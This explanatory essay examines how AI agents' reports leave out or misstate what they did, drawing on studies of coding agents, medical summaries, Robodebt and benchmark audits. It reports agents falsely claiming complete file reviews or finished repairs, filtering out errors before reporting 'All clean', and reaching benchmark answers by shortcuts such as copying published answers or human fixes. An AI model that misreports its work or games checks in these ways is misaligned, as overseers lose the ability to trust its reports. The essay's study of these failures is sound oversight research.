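- **Can logs kept for auditors do the job instead?** If a specialist can reconstruct what an agent did, ordinary users may not need to. But an auditor usually arrives later, and may not know what the user would have found strange.

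## What agents' reports and summaries leave out

When the agent tells the owner of the design firm that "all but two have paid," it leaves out 32 payment dates, and the owner is better off without them. If the agent looked at only the ten newest invoices, it has also left out something the owner needs to know. If one of the 32 customers hasn't paid, the report is false. Researchers have tried to measure how often agents' reports fall short, but several of their figures count helpful shortening together with omissions that would have changed the reader's decision.

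Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. The main exception is hospitals, where doctors have compared AI summaries with patients' notes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for work other than coding to study, but one collection of screen-based tasks stored only actions and screen coordinates, with nothing the agent had written.

### Counting the actions in a report

The simplest approach is to count how many of an agent's actions its report never refers to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log, and then calculated:

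omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matches ÷ all actions)

A typical session had 59 actions and four claims. If each claim matches a different action, the report omits 55 of the 59 actions, or about 93 percent. Across 5,115 sessions, the average omission rate was 90.6 percent, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

A report with four claims can't cover much more than that. "I updated the tests" counts as one action even if the agent edited 12 files. A report would need about 30 claims to cover half of a typical session, and few people would want to read one that long.

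The two researchers acknowledge that reports have to be shorter than logs. They also tried a second measure, for which they gave a small Claude model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored each list with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the list is accurate and covers most of the log. The average was 0.20. Length limits this measure too. A model that correctly lists four of 59 actions, and nothing else, scores 0.13, close to the median session's score of 0.14. Neither measure can show that a report left out something the developer needed.

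Omission was also a poor predictor of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened than in other sessions.

The same study also had a more worrying result. Agents often state a plan before they start, and on average they dropped 28 percent of the planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, the sequence of actions in its report matched the log well, but the further it strayed, the more the report resembled the abandoned plan. A developer who remembers the plan could easily read such a report and conclude that everything went as expected. However, the comparison uses only six broad types of action, so it can't show that a report described any particular step the agent had skipped.

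A hand check supported the method for extracting plans. However, the model's labels for whether the log supported each claim failed the hand check described earlier, so the study's rate of unsupported claims isn't usable.

### What a reader can find out

CTXGAP, a study by Xu and colleagues, tested what someone could learn from agents' reports. It gave agents 37 issues from real Python projects. The agents investigated each issue, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risk, reporting after each stage. A model used the full record to write 4,799 questions about matters such as failed attempts, decisions and open risks. Fresh copies of the model answered the same questions from different material.

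| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The agents themselves, as noted earlier, got about 94 percent right (93.6).

The first row may be closest to how people use agents, since someone who hands over a task and comes back later may read only the last message. Scrolling back through the terminal, the text window where a coding agent works, closes about half of the gap between the reports and the full record, but requires reading about four times as much. The terminal also shortens long outputs, and most of what it misses is in the complete results of the agent's actions. The agent's private reasoning adds less than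 four points, so a supervisor could learn nearly everything the questions covered from a detailed log that leaves it out.

The gap also appears when the work succeeds. In the 30 of 37 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the final fix, the reports supported 57 percent of the answers at the last stage, compared with 92 percent for the full record.

Some omissions are harmless. One agent working on pytest, a program for testing Python code, ran a command that undid the agent's changes and then crashed before running any tests. The agent restored the changes from a backup and repeated the comparison successfully, and its reports gave only the final result. CTXGAP counts the episode as unrecovered information, but a supervisor who has the working fix probably doesn't need to know about it. The password problem in Django that another agent found but didn't report mattered more, because it could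 still affect people using the software.

To find out how much of the gap came from trivial questions, Xu and colleagues had two language models rate 200 of the questions. Of those that could be scored, both models rated 125 as useful to a supervisor for judging progress or risk, or for deciding what to do next. Readers of the reports answered 55 percent of these correctly, compared with 91 percent for readers of the full record. The reports therefore left out much that the two models rated as useful, though no person has rated the questions in the same way.

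No people read the reports in the main test either. A busy supervisor might skim and do worse than a model, and an experienced one might guess correctly from knowledge of the project. The same model, HY4-preview, also extracted the facts, wrote and answered the questions, and did much of the grading, which could have skewed the questions toward exact names and other details. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same sessions with a DeepSeek model, the gap was 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. The choice of tasks may matter more. The 37 tasks were not chosen at random and included relatively few hard ones, and the gap was 46 points in another 39 tasks.

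### Why mentioning a problem wasn't enough

CTXGAP suggests that having agents mention everything that went wrong would help less than one might expect. Two people examined 195 facts that readers had been unable to recover from the reports. They estimated that 55 and 59 percent of the missing information concerned things that the reports mentioned in too little detail to answer the question, and that 42 and 34 percent concerned things that the reports didn't mention at all.

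In one Django session, for instance, the agent had tested its work with a fake version of psql, a command-line program for databases, according to the report. The agent had written two scripts for this. One recorded the settings that reached the fake program, and the other tried the connection with and without a password. Nobody could tell from the report what each script was called or what it did, so a question about those details couldn't be answered from it.

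The researchers then took 99 facts like this one and added text to the reports. An extra mention of the event changed the score by −0.2 points, which is not a detectable effect. When they added evidence from the record instead, readers scored 19 points higher than with the extra mention. This is partly due to the test's design, since the questions are about details that a bare mention doesn't contain. The researchers also chose the evidence with the correct answers in front of them, and some passages nearly quoted the answer. Without the closest matches, the gain was about 14 points.

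A brief mention of a problem may be much more useful to someone who can ask questions than the experiment implies, because CTXGAP's readers couldn't ask any. Suppose the design firm's agent adds, "I had some trouble with the date filter." The owner can't tell from this whether any October invoices are missing, but now has a reason to ask, and agents answer detailed questions about their work well.

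Part of the gap comes from how agents write, not from limited space. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same total length. On the sessions where they could compare the two versions, correct answers rose from 67 to about 75 percent. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of fact that reports usually miss made no further difference. The model had the full record because it rewrote the reports after the work was done, so agents may not improve as much while they are still working.

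### Silence and false claims

A reader who doesn't know about a gap is in much the same position whether the agent didn't mention it or denied it. Researchers still need to count omissions and denials separately, because a check for false statements alone will miss the omissions.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* counted omissions and false claims separately in its file reviews, where the instructions told agents to explain what they had covered. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of the 774 runs that left a file unread, almost twice as many as the 213 in which it didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in the other 152.

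Models differed a lot in how often they made false claims and how often they left gaps unmentioned. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in eight of its 100 runs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 36. But Grok also left 54 gaps unmentioned, and Claude left none. Grok looks better if only false claims are counted, but 62 of its reports were misleading, compared with 36 of Claude's.

All the files fit within the amount of text each model could take in at once, so the agents had little reason to skip any. The researchers also set a low standard for coverage, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The study's limitations are that it used a language model to classify the reports and that several of the models it tested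 have since been succeeded by newer ones.

False claims are common in ordinary work as well. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from developers' own sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37.24 percent. A hundred of the reports had two or more. To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they analysed a separate set of 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point:

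- **Overstated success (69 percent).** The agent announced that something was finished or working when its records didn't establish that.
- **Misreported observations (13 percent).** The agent gave a wrong number, a wrong account of its actions or a wrong test result.
- **Faulty technical explanations (12 percent).** The agent presented a guess about a cause as established, or stated a rule that was wrong.
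- **Misattributed evidence (8 percent).** The agent credited real work or a real result to the wrong file, feature or version.

Some claims belong to more than one type. The percentages may also overrepresent mistakes that are easy to notice, because users can only object to errors they have seen.

An omission can produce a false claim. One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and kept only the lines containing "Checked" from its output. These showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that result even when it has found problems, and the agent had filtered out the output that would have shown whether there were any. A later check found a formatting error.

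*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described unprompted, includes 679 cases, or 10.3 percent, in which an agent misrepresented its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had reported changing 15 files but had left one unchanged. Complaints like these will include few of the omissions that agents don't mention, because users rarely find them.

FaithDetector, the checker that caught most of the false claims in the test described earlier, scored 93.06 out of 100 on 2,356 claims. This score, a macro-F1, averages how well the checker handles faithful and unfaithful claims. The same underlying model scored 80.42 when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. About nine in ten of the claims that FaithDetector flagged were false or unsupported. However, it checks only the claims a report makes, so it can't detect omissions. It could catch a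 false claim such as "I reviewed every file", but it would not flag the omission if a report listed three defects and didn't mention the unread files.

Yang and colleagues warn that if developers reward agents only for avoiding false claims, agents will learn to leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent reported that it had added an explanatory pop-up in seven places, but one of them, a button on a chart, didn't have it. An accurate report would list the six places that worked and point out the missing pop-up on the button. An agent could also avoid the error by dropping the whole claim, but then the user wouldn't learn about the successful changes. The researchers suggest testing evaluations with overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work to make sure that the accurate one scores best.

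### True readings at the wrong time

Agents can check the record and still get the answer wrong. After submitting a fix, one agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported that a website was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) studied this kind of mistake in a data service that links separate storage sites. Changes take time to spread between the sites, even when everything works. Agents had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked the site every three seconds and counted the task as successful if a file of the right size was there within 30 seconds.

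Seven models made eight attempts each. Of the 56 attempts, 33 met the deadline and 23 missed it. The agents reported 21 of the 23 failures as complete, and in 20 of those cases they had looked at the state of the service first. In six, the agent found nothing at the target site and reported success anyway. In five, it saw that the service had accepted the transfer job and took this to mean that the file had arrived. In four, it mistook the size of a whole folder for the size of the file. In the last five, the file arrived too late. (Another count in the paper gives four late arrivals, with the file never reaching its destination in the other 19 failures.)

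Timing matters because an agent that checks for a file learns only whether it is there at that moment. Ten seconds into the task, the file hadn't arrived in any of the 56 attempts. After 20 seconds it had arrived in 15, and after 30 seconds in 33. An agent that looked after ten seconds would have correctly found no file, even if the transfer was about to succeed. An agent that looked after 40 seconds could have seen the file but couldn't have told from that whether it had met the deadline.

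The agents' original instructions didn't include the deadline. In another set of attempts, the researchers gave the agents the exact target and deadline and told them to keep checking. These instructions reduced failures from 23 to eight out of 56, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

Suppose an agent checks the ledger on 5 December and correctly reports that a customer has paid an invoice. The owner can't tell from this whether the customer paid by the due date of 30 November. Opening the ledger would help only if it showed the payment date and not just the current status.

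Reading the agent's log cannot replace checking the storage sites directly. The researchers had a language model judge each attempt from the agent's actions and final answer, without access to the sites. It accepted none of the 23 failures but only 13 of the 33 successes. The log showed the commands the agent had sent and what came back, which often wasn't enough to establish whether the file had arrived in time.

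The researchers got much better results when an agent could report completion only after the separate program had confirmed it. They allowed retries and slowed the transfers artificially in half of the attempts. Of 112 attempts, 109 ended in a confirmed completion, and no later reading contradicted any of them. This worked because somebody had defined success in advance as a file size that a program could read, but many requests to an agent are vaguer.

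*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in agents repairing broken business software. In 595 attempts at tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the necessary repair, yet they declared 549 of those attempts complete. Other agents made every necessary change but declared success before the service had recovered.

The newest models may be starting to understate their progress instead. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents in simulated customer service end each message with a label for the stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label in at most 12 percent of mid-task messages, usually because they named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task, once the researchers had removed some stray formatting. After a task was complete, it was right only 48 percent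 of the time, and all its errors understated its progress. Some of these tasks ended with the agent handing the customer over to a person, and a model might reasonably label those unfinished. Understating progress usually does less harm than overstating it, because a user who checks a finished job loses only a few minutes, while a user who believes an unfinished job is done may not check it at all.

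### Summaries of patients' records

Hospitals use language models to summarise records that other people wrote. A doctor may find hundreds of pages of notes in a patient's file, so some shortening is unavoidable, but a bad omission can affect treatment.

Doctors seem to find omissions in AI summaries of patients' files more often than hallucinations, which are statements that the record doesn't support. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such summaries. Most of the feedback was positive, but the physicians complained about missing or confusing information more often than about hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 omissions and five hallucinations, apparently from the same evaluation.

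Even rare hallucinations can be dangerous. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the notes called it "moderate". A doctor relying on that word might have chosen the wrong treatment. Anyone can find this kind of error by comparing the sentence with the notes, but to find an omission, a doctor has to read the notes without knowing what to look for.

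Omissions and hallucinations were about equally common in an older study. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise 100 visits to a hospital in San Francisco. According to Lin and colleagues, 47 percent of the GPT-4 summaries contained omissions and 42 percent contained hallucinations. Both models are now several generations old, so we can't assume that current ones do as badly.

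Comparing rates across studies is risky. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. A rate of 47 percent could mean that nearly half of the summaries were dangerous or that nearly half left out something one reviewer wanted.

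Lin and colleagues at Stanford have the clearest way of separating harmful omissions from ordinary shortening. They count a sentence in the clinical notes as omitted only if it is important enough to belong in the summary and the summary doesn't cover it. They measure importance by what doctors included in past summaries. They took the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, about 2.9 million sentences, and had a language model compare each sentence with the summary a doctor had written at the time.

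The doctors left out most of what was in the notes. Their summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9 percent of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5 percent. The remaining 63.5 percent had no connection to the summary. A typical one recorded that the doctor had checked the patient's other systems and found nothing wrong. A measure that counts everything left out, like the one for coding agents, would make these doctors look almost as bad as the agents. A high omission rate is therefore little evidence of a summary's quality until someone has decided what belonged in it.

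The Stanford team used the doctors' choices to train a model, OmitEHR, that predicts which sentences a doctor would include. For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one, and OmitEHR presents any that the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

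Two doctors then reviewed ten possible omissions from Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary of each of 25 hospital stays. On average, at least one doctor agreed that 5.6 of the ten were clinically meaningful. The figure was 3.3 when a language model, instead of OmitEHR, judged importance. An average of 5.6 is a lot for a single summary, but the count is generous because one doctor's agreement was enough. A model also wrote a short explanation of each possible omission, which may have made it sound more important. The doctors reviewed only AI summaries, so the result doesn't show that a colleague would have left out less. OmitEHR also learned from doctors' habits, so it can't identify something as important if doctors have habitually left it out.

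A Dutch hospital compared discharge summaries written by physicians with ones written by a language model in April 2025. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs without knowing who or what had written each summary. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians', with a median of 5 out of 5 for both. They were less complete, at 4.5 against 5, but more concise, at 5 against 4.5. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both, because the AI summaries' higher conciseness scores offset their lower completeness scores. However, both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5 percent of cases when a physician had written it and only 85.3 percent when the model had, and they rejected nine AI summaries outright.

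## What totals, averages and scores hide

A correct aggregate, such as the tied totals in the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries, can still mislead. This matters for agents because a total, an average or a percentage is often the natural answer to a question about hundreds of records.

### A better total from worse work

Imagine a help desk that sorts its tickets into simple and hard ones and counts how many it resolves each month:

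| | Simple tickets | Hard tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 450 of 500 (90%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
| Second month | 774 of 900 (86%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 814 of 1,000 (81.4%) |

A manager who asks an agent whether the help desk is improving might hear that it now resolves 81.4 percent of its tickets, up from 75. That is true, but the help desk got worse at simple tickets and much worse at hard ones.

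The overall rate is an average weighted by each ticket type's share of the total. It was 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 in the first month and 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 40 = 81.4 in the second. If the second month had brought 500 tickets of each type, the same rates for each type would have produced an overall rate of 0.5 × 86 + 0.5 × 40 = 63. So the decline in performance lowered the overall rate by 12 points, and the easier mix of tickets raised it by 18.4. With an unchanged mix, the overall rate would have fallen, because the rates for both types fell.

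Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Whether the breakdown or the total is the better figure depends on why the mix changed. Perhaps the help desk fixed the bugs that used to cause most of the hard tickets, and only the hardest hundred remained. In that case 40 percent is a reasonable result, and the higher total fairly describes what the team achieved. Or perhaps customers with hard problems gave up and stopped writing in. The table would look the same either way, so the manager has to find out what happened to the other 400 hard tickets.

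### One average, many possible records

The statistician Francis Anscombe made up four small data sets in 1973 to persuade colleagues to draw charts before trusting their calculations. Each set in Anscombe's quartet has 11 pairs of numbers, x and y. In all four, the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. On a chart they look nothing alike:

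- The first is a loose cloud of points around the line.
- The second is a smooth curve that rises, levels off and starts to fall.
- The third is a nearly perfect straight line with a gentler slope, plus one point far above it that pulls the fitted line upwards.
- The fourth has ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19. Without that one point, there would be no slope to calculate.

The design firm could run into the same problem with a single average. An agent might report that last month's 30 customers took an average of 20 days to pay. That could mean they all paid on about the twentieth day, or that 27 paid after ten days and three after 110. The owner might shorten the payment terms in the first case, but should phone the three late customers in the second. Asking for the longest delay as well would distinguish these two cases, but extra statistics aren't always enough, since Anscombe's sets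 agree on several at once.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people because it used an average in place of their actual earnings. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, involved no AI, and its central calculation was a division.

Robodebt was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their wages. Australian law based these payments on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that help arrived when income was low. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office had only employers' reports, which covered longer periods, often the whole year.

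The Department of Human Services had compared the two sources for years. Each year it picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files where they disagreed. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for payment details. The overview of the Royal Commission's report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, describes what changed. The department now planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. It wrote to recipients and told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

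Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case, had worked full-time for half a financial year and then claimed a student payment for the other half. A simplified version of her situation, with invented amounts, shows how the error arises. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops working to study and correctly reports no earnings for the next 13. Suppose students can earn $400 a fortnight before their payment shrinks, and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar above that.

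- Earnings on the tax record: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- Average over the year: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: ($1,000 − $400) × 0.5 = $300 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: 13 × $300 = $3,900
- Debt with the scheme's 10 percent penalty: $4,290

She owes nothing. The $26,000 and the average are both correct, but she earned none of the money while she was studying. The errors don't cancel out over the year, because the average understates her earnings in the first half, when she wasn't claiming anything.

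Few recipients had the steady income that would have made averaging safe. Peter Whiteford analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit. More than 80 percent of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

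The letters made matters worse by asking people to confirm their employer's name and their annual earnings without warning them that the department would average the amount to calculate debts. Some people confirmed the amount because it was right for the year. Others never got the letter because they had moved. To disprove a debt, people needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those the online system had processed, had debts based on averaging, and their debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

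The department had good reason to check recipients' declarations against tax records. Some people had been overpaid, and even honest recipients found it hard to report irregular wages correctly. A mismatch with the annual total justified opening a file, which is how the department had used it before, but it couldn't show what anybody had earned in a particular fortnight.

Several people who should have stopped the scheme relied on summaries of it. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal ministers approved in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said the way of assessing income would stay the same. After a good deal of input from the department, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately. Ministers then cited that conclusion to critics. A tribunal overturned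 individual debts because an average couldn't prove them, but the department corrected those cases and continued the scheme. This was easier because the tribunal's decisions weren't public.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

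The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission gives similar figures of A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. Adding the refunds to the cancelled debts would probably count some debts twice, because the cancelled total is close to the court's figure for all the debts, paid and unpaid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, presumably a broader count.

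The budget package that included Robodebt was meant to save $1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, after a court approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people this June. The money doesn't cover everything people lost. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* recounts how the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them.

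The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. That would probably have exposed the averaging sooner, since anyone who read the rule would have seen the division.

### When the score becomes the goal

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded the popular version of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

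If a help desk manager offers staff a bonus for resolving more than 80 percent of tickets, they can earn it by solving more problems, but also by closing tickets early or sending the hard ones to another department. The percentage of tickets marked as resolved would still be correct, but the manager could no longer infer from it that customers were getting help. Reading 20 closed tickets would probably show what staff had done, especially if the same customers had written in again the next day.

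AI developers have a similar problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. A benchmark usually reduces an agent's work to a pass rate. Developers compete on these scores and customers use them to choose products, so developers are under a lot of pressure to raise them. Agents can also raise a score without being told to, by finding a way to the right answer that the benchmark's designers didn't foresee.

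Researchers started finding many such cases when they read the logs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used a language model to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had found the benchmark itself on Hugging Face and looked up the answers. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A pass rate counts a booking on the wrong card the same as no booking at all, though the difference would matter a lot to an airline's customers.

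The logs also showed that some scores were too low. Agents in one benchmark had instructions not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the answer but withheld it because it was uncertain whether the evidence was sufficient. In an airline test, the researchers discovered a data leak that invalidated the results of one agent design. They had already paid for the runs and had to leave that design out.

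### The airline that graded correct answers as wrong

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-Bench Airline as its main case study. In this test, the agent plays a customer service worker. A simulated customer asks for something, such as a refund or a different flight, and the agent has to look up the booking, follow the airline's written policy and make any changes.

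Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 agents by the share of tasks each got right on all five attempts. The agents averaged 20.8 percent. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every attempt would score only about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, since either pattern suggests that the task itself might be broken. They then had two language models read the logs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy didn't allow, so an agent that followed the rules would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading, including a tool for upgrading seats that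 changed only the price.

Removing the 25 flawed tasks from the set of 50 raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, though the agents hadn't done anything differently. They averaged about 10.4 successes on all 50 tasks and 10 on the remaining 25, so they had passed almost none of the flawed ones.

The corrected score may be slightly too high, though. The two models were told to look only at failed runs, so they couldn't find tasks that were broken in the agent's favour. Checking suspicious successes might have brought the average down again.

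Even the corrected score left out things an airline would want to know. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant something like an improper refund. Both models are old, but an airline choosing between two current models with equal scores would still have to look at how each one fails.

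Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut it found in the test may not exist. For example, an agent that copies answers from a website has shown that it can search, but not that it could answer a question nobody has posted. Their argument seems right, though some people would say that results are what count and that finding an unexpected shortcut shows ability. The designer still has to decide which abilities the test is for, and designers often leave that vague.

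Two audits from July 2026 suggest that the airline test isn't an isolated case. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks. In one task, an agent had to run three programs that reproduce a scientific result and then report the label of the orange line on the final chart. It read the label in the code that draws the chart and never ran the programs. Another benchmark asks agents to fix bugs in real software, and some agents found the human programmers' fix in the project's later history.

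Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, tried to put a number on the effect. They subtracted the score an agent gets without a shortcut from the score it gets with one:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

The audit covered 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. Where the two scores could be compared, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a G of 1.00 means that the whole score came from the shortcut. In one task, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient way to sort data. It submitted a solution that was already public and got full marks, and the log contained no sign of a search. These comparisons only cover cases where a shortcut existed, so they don't mean that the average benchmark score is inflated by half. But on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, 67 percent of the logs contained evidence of shortcuts.

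### Who reads the logs

A single benchmark task can use more than 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is too much for people to read by hand, so language models do most of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that a model judging the logs can make mistakes just like the agents it judges. Somebody then has to evaluate the judge, and perhaps also check whatever evaluates it. Using a model as a judge also costs money that researchers could spend on more test runs.

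They reply that log analysis can be useful even when it is imperfect. Looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still read logs reasonably well. A model judging a log also reads it only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its growing history at every step. They think researchers learn more from reading a few logs closely than from another batch of scores.

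The results from the airline test give this reply some support. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Both missed very little, but relying on GPT-5 alone would have removed 12 sound tasks. People also disagreed to some extent, as an earlier audit by a team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were on the researchers' list. The comparison may overstate the models' accuracy, since the researchers made their final decisions after the models had flagged tasks for them.

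Mohl and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared models with human reviewers. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.74 at spotting tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.14 at spotting broken tools. Missing context caused some of the errors. In one benchmark, agents are supposed to install the software they need, but the models often reported the missing software as a fault. Mohl and colleagues recommend that a person verify what the models flag, and acknowledge that their own reviewers may have missed problems too.

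Shao and colleagues made that sort of verification easier. Their judge has to show that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result, citing the exact place in the log or file for each. A separate check rejects any citation to a line that doesn't exist. A person who doubts the verdict can then go straight to the cited lines instead of searching the whole log.

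So the reply works well for models that choose which logs people should read, but less well for models that decide on their own what the logs mean. Even a model that judged logs perfectly would miss some flaws, because a bug in the grading program may leave no trace in the agent's log.

### What only a total can show

Someone reading records one at a time can miss a gradual change, because no single record shows it. If the design firm's customers slowly start paying later, the owner may never notice it in the ledger, because some invoices have always taken 20 days and others 50. Suppose the average payment time rises from 31 days in one quarter to 38 in a quarter a year later, with 100 invoices in each, and individual times typically vary by about 15 days around the average. The uncertainty in each average is then 15 ÷ √100, or 1.5 days, and the uncertainty in the difference is about 2.1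 days. The seven-day rise is more than three times that, so it's very unlikely to be chance.

Each person who challenged a Robodebt debt had one set of payslips, and could use it to prove only that the average was wrong for them. Whiteford needed the government's data on large numbers of recipients to show that it was wrong for nearly everybody. The tribunal members who saw one case at a time couldn't have worked that out from the payslips in front of them.

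Totals can also help people choose which records to open. Kirgis and colleagues found the broken airline tasks by starting with pass rates, and the Department of Human Services once used annual income in the same way. An agent could do this for the design firm's owner by breaking down a total by customer, invoice size and month, and pointing out the groups that look odd. It would also produce false alarms. If an agent tries 20 independent breakdowns, each with a 5 percent chance of looking unusual by accident, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The owner would have to open a few invoices in the odd group, or a random sample, to find out whether anything was wrong.

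## Whether people who only supervise notice faults

Opening a few odd invoices helps only if the owner can recognise what is wrong with them. That may get harder after an agent has done the bookkeeping for a year. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in pilots, power plant operators and many students, but they still disagree about how much it affects experienced people.

### The ironies of automation

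Factories and power plants automated early, but most kept operators in the control room in case something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes these operators worse at the job it leaves them. An engineer may automate a plant because human operators are unreliable, but engineers make mistakes too, and the operators still have to do whatever the engineer couldn't work out how to automate.

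The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails, but the skills needed to take over fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has only watched for several years may have become a novice again, and may not know whether a swinging reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. The plant also tends to need a person when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine operation.

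People who only supervise also lose knowledge of the process, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of operators who had once run the plants by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. An owner who kept the design firm's books for ten years may know that one client always pays in two instalments, and so may doubt a report that this client has paid in full on the first of the month. A successor who has only asked the agent would have no reason to doubt it.

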